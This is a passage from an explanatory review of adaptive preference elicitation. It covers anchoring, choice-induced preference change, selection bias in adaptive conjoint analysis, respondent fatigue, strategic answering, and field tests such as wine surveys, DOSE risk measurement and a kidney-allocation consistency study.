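The best evidence that these effects fade comes from Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*. People completed a series of double-bounded valuations. The first valuation showed the usual problems, with the two answers implying different values and the first price acting as an anchor. As Hess and colleagues describe the results, both problems shrank with repetition and eventually disappeared. People seemed to be learning both how the questions worked and what they thought the goods were worth.

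This finding is important for query budgets because it means a few more questions can improve the answers. It seems to conflict with the sound experiments, in which nine rounds of practice made no difference. Practice may have made no difference there because participants kept pricing the same sound, so they could base each new price on the last one.

Anchors could fade even if practice doesn't help, because the first price may set a precedent that leaves later prices with less influence. Later prices did have less influence when Ariely and colleagues suggested three in a row. To rule this explanation out, researchers have to check whether people who started from different prices end up with the same values. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues reject coherent arbitrariness and conclude that preferences converge on what standard economic theory would expect. Their result is good evidence that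 practice can help, but a designer shouldn't count on it, because the result with sounds was the opposite.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

The act of choosing could also change later answers. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. The traditional explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people feel uneasy about the good points of the option they gave up, so they persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

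This would be a serious problem for an adaptive learner, because each answer would help create the preference it was meant to measure. Near-ties would be especially risky because the rejected option has so much in its favour.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the experiment can give this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose half of the participants truly prefer item X and the other half item Y, and that every ranking or choice matches a person's true preference 80% of the time. Of the people who rank X higher at the start, 68% will do so again at the end. Of those who also choose X in between, 76% will. The percentage is higher because the choice helps to identify the people who preferred X all along, not because choosing X made them like it more.

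To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants make their choice after finishing both rankings. The item they later chose had already risen between the two rankings, so the choice couldn't have caused the rise. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in Chen and Risen's general proof but recovered part of the result. The mistake doesn't affect the example above or undermine the experimental finding.

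Later studies looked for the effect in ways that avoid this flaw. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people rate holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing preferences couldn't guide, and found that the ratings still changed. Johansson and colleagues (2013) misled people about which option they had picked, a technique called choice blindness, and also found that choices can affect later preferences. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled the results of corrected free-choice experiments and concluded that the effect is real.

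A large experiment with real money found no evidence that choosing an option makes people more likely to choose it again. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) first offered people a choice between a lottery and an alternative randomly selected to be obviously better or obviously worse. The alternative determined whether people chose or rejected the lottery, so this choice revealed nothing about their tastes. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one. Those who had chosen the original lottery were almost exactly as likely to choose it again as those who had rejected it.

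These results are compatible because the experiments tested different kinds of choices. Lotteries have clear payoffs and probabilities, while someone who rates a holiday destination by name alone can much more easily change their mind. The lottery experiment also deliberately made the first choice easy, so it provides little evidence about near-ties. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they didn't test whether difficult trade-offs change preferences.

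The available study most like a long series of queries is *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of data from 30 people. They first said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. They picked the snack they had valued more highly only 64% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted the choices better by assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered that of the rejected one, by an average of 18 cents.

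Some of that improvement could arise without any change in preferences because, as Chen and Risen argued, each choice reveals something about what the person liked all along. But 60 of the pairs came up twice, and people were less likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were further apart. If their values were fixed and their errors independent, they would be equally likely to repeat a choice however far apart the occasions were. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out the value of a snack while deciding, and that a frame of mind, such as a craving for salt, can last for several choices.

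If a craving for salt lasts for ten queries, all ten answers will favour salty snacks. A learner that treats each answer as independent will count them as ten separate pieces of evidence for a lasting taste, and will be overconfident as a result.

### What is there to distort?

Whether an order effect distorts a person's preferences depends on whether those preferences were settled before the interview. If they were, any answer that departs from them is an error. The economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and experience. On this view, early answers are rough attempts, and they should be judged against the preferences the person would reach with enough experience. The fading of anchors in the 2008 study supports this view, which would justify giving later answers more weight as long as the person isn't getting tired.

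The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. If so, there may be no earlier value for an answer to misrepresent. Burone and Leitner ask of their own survey whether a true willingness to pay exists at all. But even a constructed preference can rest on better or worse grounds. On this view, an influence distorts an answer if the person wouldn't accept it as a reason. Someone who learned that their social security number had raised their offer for a keyboard would probably want to reconsider, while someone reminded of fairness to foreign reporters might be glad of the reminder.

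If preferences are coherent but arbitrary, the main error is false precision. A respondent who would accept anything from 5 to 20 hours of work per dependent has a real preference, but it is a range. A learner that reports 14 hours treats a number set by earlier answers in the interview as a value the person already held.

These accounts can all be true of the same person. Someone may be certain that dependents should count, discover during the interview that years on the waiting list matter too, and have only an arbitrary idea of how to weigh one against the other. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018) add a fourth possibility, that some values are neither consistent nor well founded. They developed tests to tell the four types apart in a survey about paying more for renewable energy in Chile.

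### Would another order have given the same weights?

A designer can test whether question order changes the learned weights without settling this debate. The simplest test is to randomly assign people to interviews that open with different queries, then compare the average results. The comparison should use ratios of weights, such as hours of work per dependent, because one order might make answers noisier and shrink all the weights together.

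Averages can hide effects that raise some people's results and lower others', so a system that learns individual values needs to interview each person twice. Some people should get the same opening questions both times, and others should get different ones. The first group is necessary because people give different answers to repeated kidney queries even when question order isn't the cause. If the learned ratio typically shifts by two hours between interviews with the same opening and by five hours when the opening changes, the opening is affecting the results. The learner's margin of error should then be wider, since it allows only for noise in the answers.

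Passing this test doesn't prove that the weights are right. If every version describes the patients in the same slanted way, every order will give the same slanted result. Ariely and colleagues saw something similar when small groups bid against one another in auctions to be paid for hearing the sound. The bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with a suggested price of $1 earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for those that had started at 10 cents. Failing the test doesn't establish which order is better, as the question about Communist reporters shows.

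Even when the starting question changes people's answers, many conclusions can still hold. To compare people's well-being, counting both spending and health, Burone and Leitner estimated what each person would have said from each starting offer. Changing the starting offer reversed few of the rankings overall, but noticeably more among people with similar spending. Similarly, suppose a system estimates that one dependent counts as much as 10 hours of work after one opening question and 14 hours after another. It can still choose confidently between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who works 5 or 25 more hours. The choice depends on the opening question only when the difference is between 10 and 14 hours.

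## Does choosing questions from earlier answers bias the estimate?

Adaptive questioning could bias the estimated weights even if earlier questions didn't affect how people answer later ones. The learner uses the same answers both to choose questions and to estimate the weights, so an error in one answer can enter the estimate twice. Hauser and Toubia (2005) argued in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this was happening in adaptive conjoint analysis, a popular market research method.

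In these surveys, people see two products and rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. After each rating, the program updates its estimate of the person's weights, then looks for a new pair that, by this estimate, the person would value almost equally.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

Suppose someone shopping for a laptop bag gives a weight of 2 to a handle and 1 to a logo. The first question compares a bag that has only the handle with one that has only the logo. An accurate rating of the difference would be 1, but this person's rating is off by +2 or −2 with equal probability, so it is either 3 or −1. The second question compares two bags that differ in only one feature, and the answer gives that feature's weight without error. The program chooses whichever feature now looks less valuable, to keep the two bags as evenly matched as possible.

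| Error in the first rating | First rating | Feature measured second | Estimated weight of the handle | Estimated weight of the logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | Logo | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | Handle | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Average | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |

On average, both estimates are too high by 1. That is 50% of the handle's true weight and 100% of the logo's, so the relative error is larger for the smaller weight.

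The bias arises because the second question corrects the estimate for only one of the two features, and the first rating determines which one. An error of +2 makes the handle look better than it is, so the program measures the logo and the handle's estimate stays too high. With an error of −2, the program measures the handle instead, and the logo's estimate stays too high. If the program always measured the logo second, it would estimate the handle's weight at 4 or 0, averaging the correct 2, and the logo's weight at 1 every time. Always measuring the handle second would also remove the bias. With either fixed choice, the first rating would be just as inaccurate, but its errors would cancel out on average.

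Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. A program that picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference tends to pick one whose difference it has underestimated. If two possible questions each have a true difference of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 5 or 15, then at least one prediction is 5 in three-quarters of cases, and the chosen question's predicted difference averages 7.5. The person's rating is therefore 2.5 higher than predicted, on average, and the program usually responds by raising its estimates of the weights.

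Hauser and Toubia prove that choosing questions from earlier answers inflates the estimated weights when there are two features. They say in the paper's *Technical Appendix* that they couldn't find a general proof, so they relied on simulations for realistic surveys.

### How large is the bias?

In a simulation, 1,000 respondents with the same ten weights, from 10 to 100, each answered 20 adaptive questions. The estimates were too high for every weight, by 18% for the smallest and about 12% for the largest.

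If every weight had been too high by the same percentage, the trade-offs would still have been correct. But price had one of the smaller weights, so the program overestimated it by a larger percentage than most. It therefore estimated that people would pay $142 for the most valuable feature, when the true figure was $150. A company could lose money from this error if the feature's cost fell between the two figures, but most decisions would be unaffected.

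To confirm the cause, Hauser and Toubia kept the questions that the program had chosen but had the simulated respondents answer them with new random errors. The bias disappeared. The weights had therefore been inflated because the same errors affected both the choice of questions and the estimate, not simply because the questions compared evenly matched products.

The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions before levelling off. Hauser and Toubia warn that this growth could be mistaken for a real change in what people want. So if a person's estimated weights drift during an adaptive interview, researchers can't assume that the person has learned something, grown tired or changed their mind.

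The researchers also compared data from real people who had answered 16 questions about laptop bags. 80 people, chosen at random, got adaptive questions, and the other 88 got a fixed set. The estimated weights were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group. The estimates suggest that this group would pay about $28 for a handle, compared with $16 in the fixed group.

This comparison is only suggestive. Nobody knows the true weights, and the two groups may have had somewhat different tastes. Three of the ten weights were lower in the adaptive group, and the smaller weights weren't significantly more inflated than the larger ones. The average gap is also much bigger than in the simulations, so something else probably contributed. People may exaggerate small differences between products because they like to use the whole rating scale, as Green and colleagues had suggested in 1991.

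Adaptive questions can also make weights look too small. When Hauser and Toubia simulated people with different weights and pooled all their answers, the resulting estimate was 41% too low. In the laptop bag example, the program directly measures how much people care about the handle only for those who seem to care less about it than about the logo, so those measurements understate how much the average person cares. Replacing people's random errors with new ones doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from real differences between people.

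### Does the same thing happen with choices?

These results concern ratings, but most systems in this field ask people to choose between options. Hauser and Toubia tested polyhedral question design, an adaptive method for choices, on 200 simulated respondents. They found no significant difference from fixed questions in how the errors varied with the size of the weight. Importantly, their analysis combined each person's answers with an estimate of how weights vary across the population.

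Choices can still produce a large bias if the analysis doesn't include such information. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed an experiment in which examiners repeatedly picked the better of two school essays. One group compared 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Another group compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. The table shows the standard deviation of the essays' estimated quality. The last column also includes some further comparisons of the same essays.

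| Method of analysis | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original published analysis | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Most common correction in this field | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Correction that worked best for adaptive pairs | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

In the original analysis, the essays seemed to vary almost three times as much in quality when the pairs were chosen adaptively. The adaptive method increasingly pairs essays of similar estimated quality. When two strong essays meet, one has to win, even if only by luck, and the model raises its estimated quality for beating a strong opponent. The luck would even out after enough comparisons, but 14 per essay is too few.

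The best correction treats each essay as if it had won an extra 0.3 comparisons and lost an extra 0.3, spread evenly over all the other essays. This pulls the estimates towards one another, most strongly for essays with extreme win-loss records. A stronger version lowered the adaptive figure to 1.43, but it seemed to overcorrect with random pairs.

The two groups had different examiners, which could explain some of the gap. But Hamilton and Tawn also simulated 100 items of known quality, with pairs chosen as in a Swiss tournament, and found the same pattern of overestimating strong items and underestimating weak ones. This inflated spread makes judges look more consistent than they are. Concern about this led the largest platform for judging essays by comparing pairs to stop investigating its adaptive method.

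### Why the selection rule drops out

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied to Hauser and Toubia that a learner can ignore how it chose the questions once it has the answers. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information in the data about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each candidate set of weights. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended their argument from ratings to choices.

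With two questions, q₁ and q₂, and answers a₁ and a₂, the likelihood of a candidate set of weights w is

P(a₁ | q₁, w) × P(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, w)

The middle term, the selection rule, is the probability that the learner asks q₂ after seeing the first answer. It doesn't depend on w, because the learner chooses q₂ using the first answer and can't see the true weights. The term is the same for every candidate w, so it cancels out when the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The learner ends up with the same beliefs as if it had drawn the same questions at random and received the same answers.

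This is compatible with the laptop bag example, where the selection rule clearly caused a bias, because the two findings address different questions. Hauser and Toubia ask what the estimates would average to if one person with fixed weights repeated the interview many times. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what a learner should believe about a person after seeing one set of that person's answers.

To see how both can be right, suppose that half of all customers give the handle a weight of 2, the other half give it 6, and everyone gives the logo 1. The learner is given this information but not the type of the customer it is questioning. If the first rating is 3 and the second answer puts the logo at 1, the customer's weight for the handle could be 2, with an error of +2, or 6, with an error of −2. These are equally likely, so the learner estimates the weight at 4, the average of 2 and 6. Any other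 pair of answers reveals the customer's type.

| True weight of the handle | Estimate if the error is −2 | Estimate if the error is +2 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The estimates are biased for each type of customer, upwards for the first and downwards for the second. They are still calibrated over the population, because customers who get an estimate of 4 have an average weight of 4. The learner would reach the same estimates if it always measured the logo second. The bias comes from not knowing the customer's type, and adaptive questioning does not add to it.

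This works only if the learner knows how weights vary in the population. Otherwise it would have to use the simple arithmetic from the first example, and its estimates would average 3 for the first type and 6 for the second, or 4.5 overall, when the true average is 4. This helps explain why correcting for extreme records helped the adaptive essay comparisons so much. The reply is also weaker when a designer knows little about the people the system will question, because a poor guess about the population can leave the estimates biased even if the learner follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

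Danaf and colleagues suggest a different reason for the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulations. Before the comparisons, the simulated respondents rated how much each feature mattered to them. The program used these ratings to pick questions, but the main simulation left them out of the estimate. That would bias the estimate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate in the two-feature example uses every answer and is still biased.

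### What the reply takes for granted

An analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen only if the model includes every answer that the learner used to choose them. Danaf and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated people who chose between monthly transport plans or declined them all. The first two menus were random, and the program personalised the next 14 based on each person's earlier choices. On average, the simulated people were willing to pay $100 a month for access to public transport. The estimate was $96 using the first three menus, but $191 using only the third, the first personalised one.

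The third menu alone gives a misleading estimate because the program chose it to suit each person. The program offered more public transport to people whose earlier choices favoured it, and a model that leaves out those choices can't account for this. The bias shrank as people made more choices. With all 14 personalised menus, the estimated value of public transport was correct, although some other estimates were still inaccurate.

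Discarding answers to reduce the effects of fatigue or inexperience can bias the estimate, depending on which answers are dropped. Dropping the first five as practice would bias it if the learner had used them to choose later questions. Dropping everything after the thirtieth answer is safe if the designer fixes the cutoff in advance, because no remaining question depends on the missing answers. Dropping answers because they look inconsistent can also bias the estimate, since that decision depends on what the person said.

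The reason questioning stops also matters. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) prove in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* that their estimates of the risk of a wrong recommendation remain valid under adaptive questioning if the choice of each new question, and the decision to stop, depend only on the questions and answers so far. A program can easily follow this rule, but the person answering can also quit. If people quit when the choices become too hard, the point at which they quit suggests that they found the last options almost equally good. A model that treats quitting as unrelated to preferences ignores this information.

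The reply also requires the learner to have the right model of how people answer. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated a program that stops asking questions once it calculates at most a 10% risk that its recommendation is more than 5% worse than the best option. When the program made a cautious assumption about how noisy the answers were, the risk among the interviews that ended this way was 9.5% or less. When it initially assumed less noise and the answers were very noisy, the risk rose to more than 17%.

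The learner's model of people's preferences can also have the wrong form. Suppose a respondent in the kidney study gives a weight of 0.8 to a patient's first dependent but only 0.2 each to the second and third, while the learner assumes that every dependent counts equally. Questions that cover the whole range would give an estimate of around 0.4 per dependent, a reasonable compromise. But if the learner keeps asking the respondent to compare patients who have two dependents with patients who have three, the estimate will settle at 0.2 and badly understate the difference between having no dependents and having one.

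*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of error in simulations, including one of preference learning. The bias was worse when the learner's model was further from the truth, and smaller when the learner assumed noisier answers. In the paper's simplest case, the best questions don't depend on the answers, so choosing them in advance would produce the same bias. The bias in that case arises because the questions cover only part of the range, not because the learner reacts to errors.

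### Fatigue makes the model wrong

A learner that assumes a constant scale uses the wrong model for a respondent who tires. Suppose a respondent choosing between kidney patients gives a weight of 1 both to having a dependent and to having waited more than five years. Early in the interview, when the scale is 1, the learner asks about patients who differ only in whether they have a dependent. The respondent picks the patient with a dependent 73% of the time. Later, when fatigue has reduced the scale to 0.7, the learner asks about patients who differ only in whether they have waited more than five years. The respondent picks the patient who has waited longer 67% of the time.

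A learner that assumes a scale of 1 throughout will interpret 67% as a weight of 0.7 and conclude that waiting counts only 0.7 times as much as a dependent, although the respondent cares about both equally. Assuming more noise helped in Sloman and colleagues' simulations, but it wouldn't correct this error. With a constant scale of 0.85, the learner would estimate weights of 1.18 and 0.82, and the ratio would still be 0.7.

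Mixing the order of the questions removes the distortion. Suppose the learner asks about each feature equally often early and late. For each feature, the respondent then favours the patient who has it about 70% of the time overall, and the learner estimates both weights at about 0.85. Both estimates are too low, but their ratio is correct, which is why fatigue did so little harm in the travel surveys that asked questions in random order.

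An adaptive learner mixes the order of its questions only if someone designs it to. Otherwise it starts with the most uncertain features, and if it uses the same prior for everyone, these will tend to be the same features for everyone. Averaging over many people then won't cancel the error, because the same features come late in most interviews and are underweighted each time.

Liu, Otter and Allenby's result still holds here, because the selection rule drops out of the likelihood. The error is in the terms for the answers, which don't account for the fall in scale. A learner that accounted for the fall to 0.7 would divide the late estimate by 0.7 and get the correct weight of 1, even without mixing the order of the questions. Danaf and colleagues suggest letting the scale vary with the question's place in the sequence, as Hess and colleagues did for the travel surveys. This requires the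 learner to estimate how much the person has tired, which is difficult in an adaptive interview.

### Is the person tired, or is the question hard?

The late answers in this example would look the same if the respondent were alert but cared less about waiting. A learner that assumes too little fatigue will underestimate the weight on waiting, and one that assumes too much will overestimate it.

The near-ties that come late in an adaptive interview add to the problem, because they push the answers towards 50% just as fatigue does. To separate the two effects, the learner would need to predict how often an alert person would choose the better patient, then treat any shortfall as fatigue. It can't make a firm prediction, because its late questions are about whatever the early answers left uncertain about the person's weights.

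Easy questions would help measure fatigue because the learner can already predict how an alert person would answer. When one patient leads by 2, a person with a scale of 1 picks that patient 88% of the time, compared with 80% at a scale of 0.7. But these questions reveal little about the weights, so a learner that maximizes information gain about the weights will avoid them late in the interview. Distinguishing 88% from 80% with reasonable confidence would also take roughly 80 such answers, which is far too many for one tired person. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the effect of fatigue from many people and assume that each new person tires in a similar way.

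The same confusion can arise with real data. In the laptop bag study, Hauser and Toubia estimated that people's ratings contained 16% more error when the questions were adaptive. Both groups answered the same number of comparisons, so survey length can't explain the gap. The adaptive questions were harder, which might explain it directly, but may also have tired people faster. Some market researchers had expected less error because they thought difficult comparisons would hold people's interest and make them think more carefully. This study doesn't support that theory, though it covers only one product and one kind of rating.

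### Answering to get better questions

A respondent who understands how an adaptive learner works can deliberately steer it. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) identifies this risk in economic experiments where people's pay depends on their answers.

For example, a program might try to find out how much a participant values a lottery ticket by asking two questions. It will pay out on one of the two answers, chosen at random. The participant values the ticket at $4. The program first offers a choice between the ticket and $5. An honest participant takes the $5, so the program lowers its offer to $3, and the participant chooses the ticket. The honest answers are worth $4.50 on average. A participant who first pretends to prefer the ticket will then be offered $7 and can accept it, which makes the two answers worth $5.50 on average. The program will then wrongly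 estimate that the ticket is worth between $5 and $7 to the participant.

With a fixed list of offers, this participant would have no reason to lie, because no answer could change the other offers. Echenique and Prasad show that adaptive questioning can also preserve the incentive to be honest in two common kinds of experiment, on attitudes to risk and on beliefs about uncertain events. This doesn't require many more questions than the obvious fast methods.

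Strategic answers are a threat only when people can gain from them and can predict how the program will react. Volunteers choosing between imaginary kidney patients have little to gain, but paid data labellers may have more if they discover that certain answers shorten their tasks or end the session early.

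## Does adaptive questioning still pay with real, inconsistent people?

Adaptive questioning may still predict people's later choices better than ordinary questions do, despite bias, fatigue and strategic answers. To test this, researchers have to interview real people with both kinds of questions. Some of the best evidence comes from market research, where Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and their colleagues developed polyhedral methods.

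### Cutting down the possible weights

With two features, each candidate set of weights is a point on a sheet of paper, and the candidates that fit a person's answers so far fill a shape with straight edges. After each new choice, the learner cuts the shape along a line and discards everything on one side. With more features the shape becomes a polyhedron, which gives the method its name.

Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, pick questions that cut through the middle of the shape, which makes the answer hard to predict, and across its longest direction, which reduces the uncertainty where it is greatest. Each question offers four options, so an answer leaves about a quarter of the shape.

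They argue that these questions shouldn't tire people, because the four options are equally good only for someone whose weights lie exactly in the middle of the shape, and anyone else has a favourite. The argument is more convincing early in an interview, when the shape is large and most people's weights are far from its middle, than after many cuts.

The researchers tried the method on 354 potential students of a business school's executive programmes, who each answered 12 questions. 95% of those who began this part of the survey finished it, and the researchers saw no sign of fatigue. But everyone got adaptive questions, so the study shows only that the method is workable. The researchers compared adaptive questions with other questions in simulations, where each simulated respondent answered 16 questions. The table shows the typical error in the estimated weights, where 1 means an error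 as large as the average weight.

| Simulated respondents | Adaptive | Random | Standard fixed set | Fixed set tuned with a pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

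When answers were accurate, adaptive questions did best, with random questions close behind. When answers were noisy, as those of tired respondents are likely to be, adaptive questions had no advantage, and the standard fixed set of questions did better if people had similar tastes.

### Recovering from a wrong answer

The 2004 method performs poorly with noisy answers because, like bisection, it can't recover from a wrong one. An early mistake does the most harm because it sends all the remaining questions to the wrong region.

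Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, fixed this by having the learner assume a certain rate of mistakes. Suppose it assumes that people choose their favourite of four options 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Before the question, each quarter of the shape has a probability of 25%. After the answer, the quarter matching it has 70% and the other three have 10% each. If the answer was a mistake, later answers can still raise the probability of the right quarter.

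The learner uses the same error rate for every person and every question. In simulations, the rate made little difference unless it implied almost random choice or almost no mistakes, which is reassuring because a designer can only guess how careful people will be. Toubia and colleagues didn't test respondents who become less accurate as the survey goes on, but they suggest letting the rate depend on a question's difficulty and position.

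### Predicting which wine people want

They then tested both versions on 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of 12 questions about wines that differed in features such as price, region and type of closure. Ten questions in each set came from the method under test and two were random. Most people got one adaptive set and one fixed set. The order of the sets varied, and unrelated questions separated them.

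Finally, people ranked six cases of wine, presented in a different style from the earlier questions. Except in Australia, where the law prevented it, they had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they had ranked highly. The table shows the average correlation between each person's ranking and the ranking predicted from their earlier answers.

| Comparison | Countries | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
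| 2004 method vs standard fixed set | Australia and New Zealand | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| 2007 method vs fixed set tuned with a pretest | Australia and New Zealand | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| 2007 method vs fixed set tuned with a pretest | United States | 0.300 | 0.293 |

The adaptive questions predicted slightly better than the fixed ones in Australia and New Zealand, but only the gain in the second row was statistically significant by the usual standard. In the United States there was almost no gain, and the fixed questions did slightly better in one of the two American groups.

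How the researchers analysed the answers mattered more. The average correlation was 0.350 when they estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone, using the 2004 method, and rose to 0.411 when they also used the pattern of weights across other respondents. That gain is larger than any in the table, and it doesn't require harder questions or more of them.

The choice of questions could still change a business decision. The researchers estimated how much of the American market for expensive wines a producer could win by combining screw caps with a $10 discount. The estimate was 39.8% using answers to the adaptive questions and 44.3% using answers to the fixed ones, a statistically significant difference. Since both sets of answers predicted Americans' rankings about equally well, it is hard to say which forecast to believe.

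This is a strong test because people answered the adaptive questions live, so any harm from the question order would have worsened the adaptive method's results. But the conditions were favourable, because ten questions are too few to tire most people and wine enthusiasts probably had settled tastes before the survey began.

An earlier field test also supported polyhedral questions. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) had 330 people answer questions about laptop bags and then choose a real one worth about $100. Their simulations suggest that adaptive questioning helps most in short interviews. It matched or beat the alternatives in every condition with few questions, but efficient fixed sets sometimes did better with many.

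### Measuring attitudes to risk

Economists use adaptive questions to measure traits such as risk aversion, a preference for safe payments over gambles. Someone might choose between a guaranteed $5 and a coin toss for $12 or nothing, and the answer determines the next offer. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a Bayesian method of this kind. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

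They also tested DOSE in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans, who had money at stake. They report that it took less time than the established methods, estimated attitudes to risk and delayed rewards more accurately, and gave more stable estimates when people answered again later. Stability is only partial evidence of accuracy, because a method that starts from the same assumptions about everyone will also start with the same question each time. Any influence that question has on later answers would be present in both surveys.

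A more convincing sign is that DOSE found a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods did. Random measurement error usually weakens the relationship between traits, so this result suggests that DOSE reduced that error.

Economic attitudes may suit adaptive questioning unusually well. A model of attitudes to risk can have only one or two unknown numbers, so a handful of answers can remove most of the uncertainty. In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) used DOSE, an adaptive method, to estimate how strongly individuals dislike losing money. Estimating many weights takes a longer interview, which gives people more time to tire or change their minds.

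### The same patients ten times

The kidney study shows how much people's moral choices vary even without adaptive questions. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that came up every time. The researchers switched the patients between left and right and changed the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice.

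Many people dropped out or skipped sessions. Boerstler and colleagues based their results on the 19 and 52 people who answered at least 300 questions. If those who stayed were unusually patient or careful, the results probably understate how much people in general would vary.

For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often each person departed from their usual choice. When almost everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people departed from their usual choice no more than about 1% of the time. For controversial pairs, the abstract reports around 10% to 18%, while the detailed results show averages of 10% to 14%. On a given pair, some people always chose the same patient and others were evenly split, but only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

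These percentages make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers 24% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), provided the answers are independent.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. In the larger experiment, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On the three controversial pairs, those answers took 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for usual answers. Keeping only answers that took at least nine seconds didn't improve consistency. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the inconsistency either. People were 99% consistent on one pair that differed in all five features, but 86% to 88% consistent on three other pairs that also differed in all five.

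The best predictor of consistency was how close in value the person considered the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that people answered controversial pairs more consistently when those weights favored one patient by a larger margin (correlation 0.43). This may slightly overstate the link, because the estimated weights came partly from the repeated answers. If someone wavers between two patients, the model will tend to assign the two almost equal values.

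### Do people's weights change from day to day?

Fixed weights can produce all of this. In the logit model, someone with a scale of 1 will choose the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time if the scores differ by 1.8, and 99% of the time if they differ by 4.6. So to test whether people's weights had changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

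In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For comparison, the researchers simulated respondents who each followed a fixed rule. Two models of the same simulated respondent agreed on about 89% of pairs, since 60 answers aren't enough to learn even a perfectly consistent rule. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated respondents never made mistakes. A real person with fixed weights who made some random errors would also fall short of 89%, so those errors could explain some or all of the gap.

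Models of different people agreed on about 73% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person did. The true gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is probably larger, because the models of different people had more data, which made them more precise. Each used all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each.

### When a person changes their mind halfway

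Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated how this kind of instability affects adaptive questioning. Each simulated person weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 queries. The researchers then tested how well the learned weights predicted that person's choices on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each condition.

The study compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One always asks about the pair closest to a tie under its current best estimate of the weights. The other is Bayesian and chooses questions by information gain, so it also accounts for uncertainty about the weights. Both beat random questions when people were consistent and the learner had the right model.

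In one set of simulations, the person's weights changed suddenly after 10, 20 or 30 queries. Some simulated people dropped every feature but the most important one, some went from considering one feature to considering all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method handled these changes well. When people dropped all but their top feature after ten queries, it outperformed random questioning again within ten more. After a complete switch, it generally did so within 20.

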